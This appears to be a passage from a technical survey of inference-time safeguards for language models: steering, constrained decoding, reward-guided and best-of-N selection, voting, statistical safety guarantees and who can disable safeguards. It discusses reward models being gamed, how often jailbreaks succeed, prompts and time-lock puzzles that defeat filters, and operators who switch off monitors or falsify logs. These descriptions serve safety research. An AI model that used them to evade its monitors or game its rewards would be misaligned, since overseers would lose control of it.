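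The average error may not settle at zero. Suppose each token keeps 80% of the previous token's alignment score, each push adds 0.5, and the score would average 0 without steering. The long-run average score is then 2.5 times the share of tokens steered. The results below use a target of 1, with p₀ and κₚ both set to 0.2.

| Method | Tokens steered | Average alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Steer 20% of tokens at random | 20% | 0.50 |
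| Also react to the current error | 27% | 0.67 |
| Also react to recent errors, with κᵢ at 0.4 | 32% | 0.80 |

Each addition brings the average closer to the target, but a gap always remains because CLABS uses a running average of errors that gives old errors less and less weight. A standard integral term would keep growing until the error disappeared, but it would make the controller harder to keep stable.

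The guarantee applies only to the simplified model and only while the steering probability stays away from 0 and 1. Eshraghi and colleagues say that they don't guarantee the behaviour of the full generation process. A real network is not linear, and one steered token can change the rest of the response.

Nguyen and colleagues' proof has a different gap. It concerns the average error over many pairs of prompts, which can be zero even when individual errors are large. If five prompts have errors of +3 and five have errors of −3, the average error is zero but every response is off target. Such an average could hide the inputs that Braun and colleagues' vectors pushed the wrong way. The integral term also removes only disturbances that steering can counteract, so some error may remain even in theory.

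Two papers from ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, make a stronger claim. Both are titled *Deterministic State-Space Governance of LLMs via Multi-Objective Optimization Envelopes and Jacobian Steering*. Das claims "deterministic alignment" under attack. The method draws a boundary around the best achievable combinations of reasoning and safety, measures how far a response has moved outside it, and pushes the response back. Das and Roy apply the correction to the logits, which makes their approach closer to controlling token probabilities than to steering activations.

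Both papers report an average "efficiency deficit" of 3.36 under attack, which measures how large a deviation needs correcting, not how many harmful responses the correction prevents. A deterministic correction can also be wrong every time, just as a deterministic response can.

### From a stable number to a stable meaning

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue in *Controllable AI* that language models need feedback to correct them while they run, because training can't anticipate every situation they will meet. They point out that engineers made jet engines and chemical plants reliable without a complete theory of how they behave, by measuring a few relevant quantities during operation and correcting them.

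The argument depends on measuring the right quantity. An autopilot that keeps an aircraft's measured altitude steady also keeps the aircraft at that height, as long as the altimeter works. A projection on the Assistant Axis is much more loosely connected to what a response means, so keeping the projection steady gives less assurance that the meaning will stay steady.

In Lu and colleagues' data, a model's position on the axis is only loosely related to how often it responds harmfully. They gave models a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The correlation between position in the first turn and the rate of harmful responses in the second was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. The roles "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but "demon" led to more harmful responses. A low projection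 is therefore a poor guide to what the model will do, but the limit still helps because responses near the assistant end were very rarely harmful.

The axis also captures only part of the model's internal activity. Together, all the directions that distinguish the roles explained 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat responses. The researchers suggest that the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the text. A model could therefore stay exactly at the limit while changing a dosage or a date from one run to the next. The response would still sound like an assistant, so a controller that tracks persona would not correct the change.

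Whether a stability proof applies also depends on the timescale. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe generation as nested processes, including the passage through the layers, the production of successive tokens and the exchange of messages with the outside world. Nguyen and colleagues' controller works across layers, and CLABS works across tokens. Persona drift happens across messages, and a proof that activations settle within one response doesn't cover a conversation in which each response changes what the user writes next.

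The most direct test of whether steering stabilises meaning would measure the model's text rather than its activations. Researchers could run each of the 1,100 jailbreaks 20 times with capping and 20 times without, then compare flip rates as well as average harm. They could do the same with reworded prompts and legitimate requests. If the projection that the controller measures became steadier but the flip rate did not fall, steering would not have stabilised the model's decisions.

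## Constraining tokens and choosing among candidate responses

Steering changes a model's token probabilities indirectly, through its activations. A developer with access to the logits can change these probabilities directly, while a developer who can only send requests can still ask for several complete responses and choose among them.

### Removing tokens that break a format

Programs that use a model's output often need it in a fixed format, such as JSON, a standard notation for labelled data. An agent that handles refunds might have to write {"refund": true} or {"refund": false}, because the payment software rejects anything else. Constrained decoding enforces the format by removing, at every step, the tokens that could not continue a valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) formally defines the usual method, a mask that sets the logits of these tokens to minus infinity. Softmax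 then gives them a probability of zero and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

Suppose the model would open with "Sure" in 50% of runs, "{" in 40% and "Here" in 10%. Only "{" can start the required JSON object, so the mask raises its probability to 100%. When the model reaches the value, it might give "true" a probability of 45%, "false" 15% and "probably" 40%. The mask removes "probably" and divides the other two by their total of 60%, which makes them 75% and 25%. Every output is now valid JSON, but two runs on the same request still give opposite decisions 37.5% of the time.

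A mask makes an unwanted token impossible at any temperature and for any prompt, which training does not. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers what the model can write, but not whether the text finishes or is correct. For example, a length limit can cut a response off before its closing bracket. When Verma gave Qwen3-8B school mathematics problems, a limit of 256 new tokens cut off 59% of the responses, compared with 0.2% at a limit of 1,024.

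A mask can also remove the right answer. The refund format has no value for "I need to see the receipt", so the model has to pick true or false. A plain-text refusal is not valid JSON, so a format without a field for refusals blocks the model's usual way of declining a harmful request.

Masking also changes how often the model produces each valid output, because the mask checks only whether a token can lead to a valid output, not how likely it is to do so. Suppose a model opens with A or B equally often, and everything it writes after B is valid, but only a tenth of what it writes after A is. Without a mask, 9% of its valid outputs begin with A. With one, half do, because the model still picks A half the time and the mask then forces a valid ending. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which a model gives equal probability to 17 valid strings, but no longer does so under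 masking. Generating whole responses and discarding the invalid ones would keep the original proportions. This takes 1.8 attempts on average in the example with A and B, but far more when valid outputs are rare.

### Valid outputs with wrong contents

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) gave 21 models separate scores for the format and the contents of their JSON outputs. Every model passed the format check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. A smaller experiment used 115 items from audio sources. The prompt always contained the schema, a formal description of the required format, and in half of the conditions the model's provider also enforced the schema.

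| Model | Format check passed, prompt only | Format check passed, schema enforced | Correct values, prompt only | Correct values, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

Enforcing the schema made little difference to the values. The share of valid outputs was still well below 100%, and GPT-5.4 passed the format check less often with enforcement than without it. A provider's option to enforce a schema therefore does not always give the guarantee that an exact mask would.

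Strict scoring can overcount content errors. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), 13 of 23 apparent errors were real, and the other 10 were harmless formatting differences, such as a missing full stop after "Inc".

Several studies have found that models reason less accurately under format constraints. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that the mask is not the main cause. A model that has to reason inside a JSON field also receives a different prompt from one that can write freely, and earlier comparisons often did not separate the effects of the prompt and the mask. When the researchers kept the prompt and the expected format the same, accuracy with masking was equal or higher. They also prove that if the right answer is valid, removing invalid alternatives can only make it more likely. In the refund example, the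 probability of "true" rose from 0.45 to 0.75. The question is not settled, since Verma blames the decoder rather than the request for a format.

Where a model reasons can affect its results more than the mask does. In one test, which asked models to join the last letters of several names, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% accuracy when it reasoned inside JSON, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points across prompts and random seeds. When it reasoned freely and a second model then extracted the answer under a mask, accuracy averaged 89.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. For two of the six models compared, however, results varied less when the reasoning was inside JSON.

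### Correcting a response as it departs from its format

In *ATLAS-RTC*, Cruz (2026) presents a controller that tightens constraints as the risk of breaking the required format rises. It estimates this risk before each token, using signals such as the model's uncertainty and the total probability of invalid tokens. At low risk it does nothing. As the risk rises, it first adjusts the logits to favour suitable tokens, then lowers the temperature, then masks invalid tokens. At the highest level it deletes the last few tokens and resumes from there under a strict mask. It backtracked about 0.8 times per response and never by more than three tokens.

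The controller intervenes mainly at structural points, such as brackets and field names, and lets the model generate the values. Cruz found that intervening in the values corrupted the output.

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 60 attempts at each of six tasks and no retries.

| Task | Success without ATLAS-RTC | Success with ATLAS-RTC |
|---|---|---|
| JSON with name, age, city | 73.3% | 95.0% |
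| JSON with title, year, director | 71.7% | 86.7% |
| JSON with country, capital, population | 25.0% | 48.3% |
| Call to a search tool | 0% | 96.7% |
| Call to a database tool | 45.0% | 78.3% |
| Call to an email tool | 16.7% | 0% |

Average success rose from 56.7% to 76.7% on the JSON tasks and from 20.6% to 58.3% on the tool calls. The abstract gives a starting point of 28.3% for tool calls, which doesn't match the results for the individual tools.

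Most of the original failures began with a word such as "Sure" or "Here" before the JSON, an error that a token controller can fix. Most of the failed email calls lacked a required field, which the controller doesn't supply. The controller cut the time for a hard JSON task from 5.5 seconds to 0.7, because the model no longer wrote long invalid outputs, but it increased the time for an email call from 1.5 seconds to 3.4.

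A higher success rate did not always mean more consistent results. On the task about countries, the success rate rose to nearly 50%. If all 60 attempts used the same prompt, the chance that two runs had different outcomes also rose, from 37.5% to 50%. The email tool, by contrast, became perfectly consistent because every call failed.

Cruz compared the controller only with ordinary decoding. A full mask would have ruled out "Sure" at the first token and could have forced every required field to appear, though it couldn't have ensured that the contents were sensible. The results therefore don't show that gradual correction is better than masking the whole format.

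### Shifting the probabilities towards a score

A program can check a bracket, but it can't check whether a response is helpful or harmless. Reward-guided decoding relies on a reward model for this, which is a model trained to score responses, usually on people's choices between pairs of them. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, describe the goal as sampling from a new distribution:

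π*(y | x) = π(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete response, and π(y | x) is the original model's probability of giving that response. The reward model's score is r(x, y), and a smaller constant β gives it more influence. Z(x) is the sum of π(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all possible distributions, this one has the highest average score after a penalty of β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model.

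For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, a careless answer that the model gives in 80% of runs and a careful one that it gives in 20%. The reward model scores them 0 and 2 respectively. With β at 1, the careless answer has a weight of 0.8 × e⁰, or 0.8, and the careful one 0.2 × e², or about 1.48. The careful answer's probability therefore rises from 20% to 1.48 / 2.28, or about 65%.

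| β | Probability of the careful answer | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 20% | 32% |
| 2 | 40% | 48% |
| 1 | 65% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 13% |

Moderate guidance improves the average response but makes the model's choice less predictable, because it moves the probability of the careful answer into the middle of the range. Only strong guidance makes the model give the careful answer consistently.

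Real models have far too many possible responses for anyone to calculate Z(x). Systems therefore guide the response token by token, using an estimate of how well each partial text is likely to turn out. The ideal estimate is

V(x, partial text) = average of exp(r(x, y) / β) over the model's own completions of that text

The system multiplies each candidate token's probability by the value of the text ending in that token, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose β is 1 and the model is equally likely to open a response with "Yes" or "Perhaps". Half of the completions after "Yes" score 2 and half score 0, for a value of (7.39 + 1) / 2, or 4.19. All the completions after "Perhaps" score 1, for a value of 2.72. The new probability of "Yes" is 4.19 / 6.91, or 61%. If the values were exact at every step, this procedure would sample from the target distribution.

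In practice the values are estimates. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the probability that the final answer will be correct, which it learns by sampling continuations. Other systems apply an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise this approach in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* because a model trained on complete responses can give fragments arbitrary scores. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found, on 50 prompts, that the scores of partial responses tracked the final scores more closely as the text grew. Guidance is therefore least reliable near the beginning of a response, where one token can determine whether the model refuses.

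Small errors in the estimates can also add up. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and the target excludes any string with a c. An ideal sampler would pick a and b equally often. If the estimated value of any text ending in a is 10% too high, the sampler picks a 52.4% of the time. This adds about two extra a's in 100 letters, which is hard to notice, but about 240 in 10,000 letters, far more than chance would produce. They propose a sampler that sometimes deletes tokens and tries another path, and they prove that this stops many kinds of error from growing with length.

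The scoring is also slow if the system calls the reward model separately for each candidate token. On a summarisation task, existing methods took an average of 19.4 seconds per response. Rashid and colleagues cut this to 2.99 seconds with a reward model that scores every possible next token in one call. Guiding fewer tokens also saves time. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervene only where the next token is uncertain. Guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best balance of quality and computation, and guiding too many sometimes made the responses worse.

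Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, score only complete responses. Their method starts with the best of four drafts and repeatedly rewrites the text after a random point. It keeps every rewrite that scores at least as well as the previous version, and sometimes keeps a worse one. This raised the score of Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had no training as an assistant, from 8.8 to 44.5 on a test of instruction following. Gains this large are possible when the original model often fails to answer the question at all.

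### Picking the highest-scoring draft

Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use a reward model. The language model writes N independent drafts, the reward model scores them, and the system delivers the highest-scoring one. Generating more drafts raises the chance of finding a good response, but also of finding one that the reward model scores too highly.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the risk of choosing the draft a reward model ranks first to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Suppose 60% of a model's drafts are correct, 39% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong but so impressive that the reward model always ranks them first. If the reward model otherwise ranks correct drafts above wrong ones, the top-ranked of N drafts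 is correct with probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.39ᴺ.

| Drafts, N | Correct response delivered | Chance that one run is correct and another wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 4 | 94% | 12% |
| 16 | 85% | 25% |
| 64 | 53% | 50% |
| 512 | 0.6% | 1% |

With four drafts, the system is both more accurate and more consistent. With 512, it is even more consistent, but almost always wrong.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed the same rise and fall in a real model. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. They also tested a penalty for answers unlike the model's typical ones. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers and used its prediction error as the penalty.

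| Test | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, picking the highest-scoring of 512 answers reduced accuracy to 1.7%. The penalty worked better on these tasks without the reward model than with it, so the reward model was making the selection worse. This can happen when a reward model overrates wrong answers. One answer to a GSM8K problem set out its working in numbered steps and scored in the 99.8th percentile, but it confused two people's laundry and got 50 pounds instead of 100.

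These experiments used a small model and fairly weak reward models. A better reward model might allow more drafts before accuracy falls, but it would not necessarily remove the problem. In a simulation by Khalaf and colleagues, a score that was wrong only about the top 5% of responses was enough to make the true quality fall eventually. They prove that, under certain assumptions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. A developer can therefore search for the best number of drafts by testing on a sample of responses, but only with a trustworthy measure of their quality.

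The same concern applies to a system that picks the draft a safety monitor rates least harmful, because it favours drafts whose harm the monitor underestimates as well as safe ones. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety, but they tested only reasoning.

### Taking a majority vote

Majority voting needs no reward model. The system samples several answers to the same question and delivers the most common one. If each of five independent samples is correct with probability p, and the wrong samples all agree with each other, the majority is correct with probability

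10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five correct samples. For p = 0.7 they are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 84%. For p = 0.4 they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, which add up to 32%.

| Samples per vote | Correct, if p = 70% | Two votes differ | Correct, if p = 40% | Two votes differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 42% | 40% | 48% |
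| 5 | 84% | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| 25 | 98% | 3% | 15% | 26% |

Majority voting makes answers more repeatable, but it lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong because, like a lower temperature, it strengthens the model's existing preferences. On a test split equally between questions the model usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong, taking five samples would make individual answers noticeably more stable but raise average accuracy only from 55% to 58%. Voting works better than this calculation suggests when the wrong answers differ from each other, because the correct answer can then win with less than half the votes.

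Voting on whether to refuse can make repeated attacks much harder. If a model complies with a harmful request in 10% of runs, a majority of five drafts will comply only 0.9% of the time. Someone who tries 20 times then has a 16% chance of success instead of 88%. But if the model complies in 60% of runs, voting raises the rate to 68%. A stricter rule would allow an answer only when all five drafts comply. This would block almost all attempts at the request with a 10% compliance rate, but a legitimate request that the model answers in 90% of runs would be answered only 59% of the time.

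The calculation also assumes that the samples make their mistakes independently. Suppose that in 20% of cases a misleading retrieved document makes every sample wrong, while in the other cases each sample is correct 87.5% of the time. Average accuracy is still 70%, but a vote of five raises it to 79%, not 84%, and no number of samples can raise it above 80%. Hägele and colleagues found the same limit when they averaged answers.

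Votes are easy to count for numbers and multiple-choice answers, but two essays or emails rarely match word for word. A system can ask another model to group responses by meaning, which adds that model's inconsistencies. The system can instead count votes on one part of the response, such as whether to grant a refund, and deliver one of the drafts that agrees with the majority. Constrained decoding helps here because it puts the decision in a field that a program can count. The explanation will still vary from run to run.

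Five samples take about five times as much computation as one, although they can be generated at the same time and the prompt can be processed just once.

### What each method stabilises and removes

| Method | What becomes more stable | Extra computation | What users can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | The form of the output | Usually small | Answers and refusals that don't fit the format |
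| Reward-guided decoding | High-scoring behaviour, if the guidance is strong | Scoring during generation | Good responses that the reward model underrates |
| Best-of-N selection | High-scoring behaviour, if N is large | N drafts and N scores | Every draft but the highest-scoring one |
| Majority voting | The model's most common answer | N drafts and a way to match them | Minority answers, including correct ones |

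Of these methods, only constrained decoding can rule out an output completely, and it requires the least computation. It suits outputs that another program has to read. Voting suits questions with a short answer that the model usually gets right. Guidance and best-of-N selection can handle open-ended responses, but they depend on the reward model. Developers who increase the guidance strength or the number of drafts may make the results worse if they don't check quality separately from the reward model's scores.

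All of these methods can reduce variety. This is harmless when a question has one right answer, but someone who asks for ten story ideas wants them to differ, and a reward model that scores one style higher will keep selecting it. Even methods designed to explore several options can narrow too early. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) develops many partial drafts at once, copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. Copying leaves fewer distinct drafts, so the method rewrites the endings of some low-scoring duplicates to restore variety.

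Disagreement between drafts is also useful information, which is lost if the system returns only the winning answer. If the refund model chooses "true" 75% of the time, five drafts will all agree in about 24% of cases and split three to two in about 35%. The payment software could process the unanimous decisions and send the close ones to a member of staff.

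## What can be guaranteed and who must apply the safeguards

Test results describe a model's past responses, but a hospital or bank that relies on the model needs assurance about future ones. Repeated testing can put an upper limit on the failure rate under fixed conditions. A proof can rule out failures, but only if its assumptions hold. Neither helps if the organisation running the model does not apply the safeguard.

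### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model with a safeguard has no failures in n independent runs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a test of n runs would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Runs with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
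|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A service that completes 3,000 test runs without a failure could still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses, or not at all. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the exact interval for a rare failure often has a lower limit of zero because the test is too small to catch one. The totals also depend on what counts as a failure, as Broadwater's results for GPT-OSS-20B showed.

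For a single prompt, the limit is usually much weaker. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives ten responses per prompt as an example of a reasonable testing budget. Ten clean responses only limit a prompt's failure rate to 26%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that tests that find no failures are still strong evidence about common failures. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. If it passes all 520 prompts in a test the size of AdvBench, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise by a factor of about 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result raises the odds by a factor of only 1.3. No practical set of prompts would be large enough for the rarest failures, and Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence.

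These calculations assume independent runs, but test prompts often share a template. Suppose 3,000 prompts come from 120 templates with 25 versions each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. By the usual approximation, they carry about as much information as 880 independent prompts, so the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Attempts by skilled testers are even less independent, because each one builds on the last. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, so the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production classifiers amount to far fewer independent trials.

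A rate can also be unclear when a model is sampled several times per prompt. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which matters to users because they receive individual responses.

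Even a well-designed test covers only the model version and kinds of request that the testers used. Suppose 5% of live requests are in a language they never tried, and the model fails on half of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 2.5%, or 25 times the 0.1% limit from 3,000 clean runs. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But most real queries are harmless, so this comparison does not show how well the tests represent real attacks.

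The limit also stops applying when the model changes. After OpenAI altered GPT-4o's system prompt overnight, clean runs from the previous day were no longer direct evidence about the system in use, so testers would have had to restart their count.

### Choosing a threshold to meet a target

Conformal risk control starts from the failure rate that a developer is willing to accept and uses labelled examples to find a setting that meets it. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, gives the rule. Each of n examples has a loss between 0 and 1, and a higher setting λ is stricter. The developer picks the lowest λ for which

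(total loss at λ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen request as a complete failure.

Suppose a developer is choosing the threshold for a monitor and has 999 labelled exchanges. The loss is 1 if a harmful response gets past the monitor and 0 otherwise. For a target of 1%, the developer can use the most lenient threshold that lets through no more than nine harmful responses in the sample, because (9 + 1) / 1,000 is 1%. For a target of 0.1%, the threshold must let through none of them.

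The expected loss on the next request is then at most α. This is an average over possible sets of examples as well as over requests, so the threshold chosen from a particular set can still give an average loss above α.

The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that shuffling the examples and the new request together would not change their joint probabilities. Attackers who adapt to the threshold break this condition, and a model update can too. If a judge model wrongly labels harmful responses as harmless, the guarantee applies to those labels, not to the actual harm.

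*NL2RCtrl* (2026) states another condition, that a stricter setting must never increase the loss on any example. A monitor that only blocks responses satisfies this, but one that triggers a new attempt may not, because a stricter threshold could reject a harmless response and the monitor could then miss a harmful one on the next attempt.

Meeting a target can mean withholding many answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculated the minimum. If a model's average error is μ and the error among delivered answers must not exceed α, the system must withhold at least

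(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its answers. One model with 72 billion parameters had an average error of 24% when extracting names from text. To reach 10%, a system would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, even if it could identify the worst ones perfectly. Kotte tested six open models on eight datasets. At strict targets, the most successful of three methods certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target.

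Kotte also applied thresholds chosen on one dataset to another, and the error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold as results came in helped when the data changed gradually, cutting violations from 60% to 4% in one test, but it did not fix those 14 cases. It also requires someone to check delivered answers quickly enough for the system to use the results.

A safeguard with several stages needs a guarantee for the whole system. According to *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026), existing guarantees do not show how to get such a guarantee from checks on separate stages. Suppose a system blocks an exchange only if both a probe and a classifier flag it. If each misses at most 5% of harmful exchanges, the system could miss up to 10%.

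Like other averages, a controlled loss also does not show whether decisions are consistent from run to run.

### A safety budget during decoding

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for a much stronger guarantee. Their method, InferenceGuard, is meant to keep responses within a safety limit "almost surely", which in mathematics means with a probability of 1. It gives each response a budget and deducts a cost for unsafe text:

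zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

Here zₜ is the remaining budget, cₜ is the safety cost at step t, and γ is a discount factor that can give later costs less weight. If γ is 1 and the budget starts at 10, costs of 2, 5 and 4 reduce the budget to 8, 3 and then −1, so the response breaks the limit at the third step.

The proof attaches an infinite penalty to any response that uses up its budget. If a way of choosing tokens has any chance of producing such a response, its average penalty is infinite. The theorem assumes that the best way of choosing tokens has a finite average penalty, so its chance of using up the budget must be zero. Costs can't be negative, because otherwise a response could go over budget and later return within it.

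The working system only approximates this. It replaces the infinite penalty with a large number. With a penalty of 1,000, a 0.1% chance of going over budget adds only 1 to the average. The system also samples several continuations at a time and keeps the ones that score best, because it can't compare every possible response. A small trained network can help by predicting whether the budget will last.

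Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of safety prompts, with a budget of 10. Every response from Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained for safety, stayed within budget, compared with 91.04% from Alpaca-7B, which had no such training. Nearly 9% of Alpaca-7B's responses therefore exceeded the budget, although under the theorem the ideal method would almost never do so. If the Beaver-7B-v3 result covers all 3,400 test prompts, the rule of three puts its true failure rate below about 0.09% with 95% confidence, but not necessarily at zero.

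The guarantee also depends on the cost being right, and in the tests another trained model supplied that cost. If that model assigns no cost to a wrong drug dose because the sentence sounds polite and helpful, the response stays within budget and the theorem still holds, but the patient gets the wrong dose. There is an exact check for valid JSON but not for harmless advice.

Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks for future work and have not yet analysed whether the guarantee would hold against them.

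### Why some prompts may always get through

Other theorems concern what safeguards can't guarantee. Training can make an unwanted behaviour very unlikely without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a suitable prompt can then make it likely again. They treat the model's probabilities as a mixture:

P = wP₋ + (1 − w)P₊

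P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and w is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Text that P₋ is more likely than P₊ to produce shifts the weight towards P₋, just as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses.

Suppose the badly behaved component P₋ has a weight w of about one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely under P₋ as under the other component. After six sentences the two components have equal weight, and after eight P₋ has 99%. The prompt length needed grows with the logarithm of 1/w, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only three sentences.

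Wolf and colleagues extend the argument to some inference-time safeguards. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour increases the length of the prompt an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. Choosing the best of n responses adds a length that grows only with the logarithm of n. In a conversation, the model's refusals shift the weight back towards good behaviour, so the attacker has to write more.

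The theorem applies only if the model can be described as such a mixture and the two components remain distinguishable as the prompt gets longer. Wolf and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 13B chat and found that behaviour deteriorated broadly as predicted. Because nobody knows how to extract the badly behaved component from a real model, they substituted a copy of the model trained to behave badly.

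The result shows that such prompts exist, but not that ordinary users are likely to write them. It applies only to the model's own responses and does not cover a separate monitor that could block the prompt or the output.

Under cryptographic assumptions, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful requests from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. A request that looks innocent can hide a harmful instruction in such a puzzle. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter does not.

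The theorem requires that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. The speed requirement is realistic, since developers want monitors to use little compute. Anthropic's and Google's probes read activations, so the theorem does not directly apply to them, but it does not show that they would succeed either.

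A related theorem shows that a filter that checks the finished response can fail even if it runs for longer than the model. The proof, however, uses a specially constructed standard of harm, under which an innocent-looking response counts as harmful because the model has hidden a harmful message in a puzzle within it. The filter can't solve the puzzle in time to find the message.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. They designed it to recover and follow hidden instructions, and an ordinary chatbot might treat the same request as harmless text. The theorems also give no estimate of how often real attacks use hidden instructions. A filter could catch nearly every harmful request written in plain language and still be unable to catch requests that hide their instructions. The researchers conclude that filters outside the model can't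 achieve safety. This is fair if safety means a guarantee for every possible model and prompt, but it is little evidence of how much harm filters prevent in ordinary use.

### Who can switch a safeguard off

An organisation that runs a model on its own computers can remove its safeguards, while a user who sends requests to a company's chatbot can only try to get around them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines how much this difference matters by rating 20 ways of governing models at inference. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that reports are true, and seven restrict what the system can do.

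Ansari based the ratings on products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services. Fifteen mechanisms, including output filters, request limits and isolated environments for tools, are based on technology that is already commercially available. Two more could be ready in two to three years, two need further research, and one is speculative. These ratings show that a provider offers the underlying technology, not that it would withstand someone trying to defeat it.

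Ansari rated each mechanism against developers, users, people who retrain the model, and deployers (the organisations that run it), each at three levels of capability. Thirteen mechanisms were adequate against users with few resources, six against those with moderate resources, and three against the most capable.

None of the mechanisms was adequate against a state-level deployer, which can run the model on its own infrastructure, switch off the filters and falsify the logs. Three offered partial protection: proof that a model ran in a secure environment, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and limits on the number of requests.

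Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can remove refusals and other behaviour that depends on the weights. Safeguards outside the model can survive if they are controlled by someone other than whoever does the fine-tuning. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model through a provider's service may weaken its refusals, but the provider can still screen its outputs or close the account. If the company downloads the weights and runs the model itself, it can leave out the screening, an activation cap, a reward model or any other inference-time safeguard.

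The ratings are largely one person's judgement, because Ansari assigned all of them and a second rater checked only the readiness of seven mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa was 0.74 with partial credit for near agreement and 0.53 without it. Seven items are too few for a precise estimate, and the check did not cover the 240 ratings against different adversaries. Ansari also questions one of those ratings. It treats reports of capability tests as adequate against people who fine-tune a model, although a skilled adversary could falsify the reports.

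The conclusion about state-level deployers depends little on the exact ratings, because a safeguard that needs the operator's cooperation can't restrain an operator who refuses to cooperate.

Even cooperative providers apply safeguards differently. Ansari found that Amazon sells a configurable filter, Anthropic enforces its rules on its own servers, and Google lets developers set thresholds for several kinds of harm. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but developers have to call it themselves. One service could therefore allow a request that another would block, even if their models are similar.

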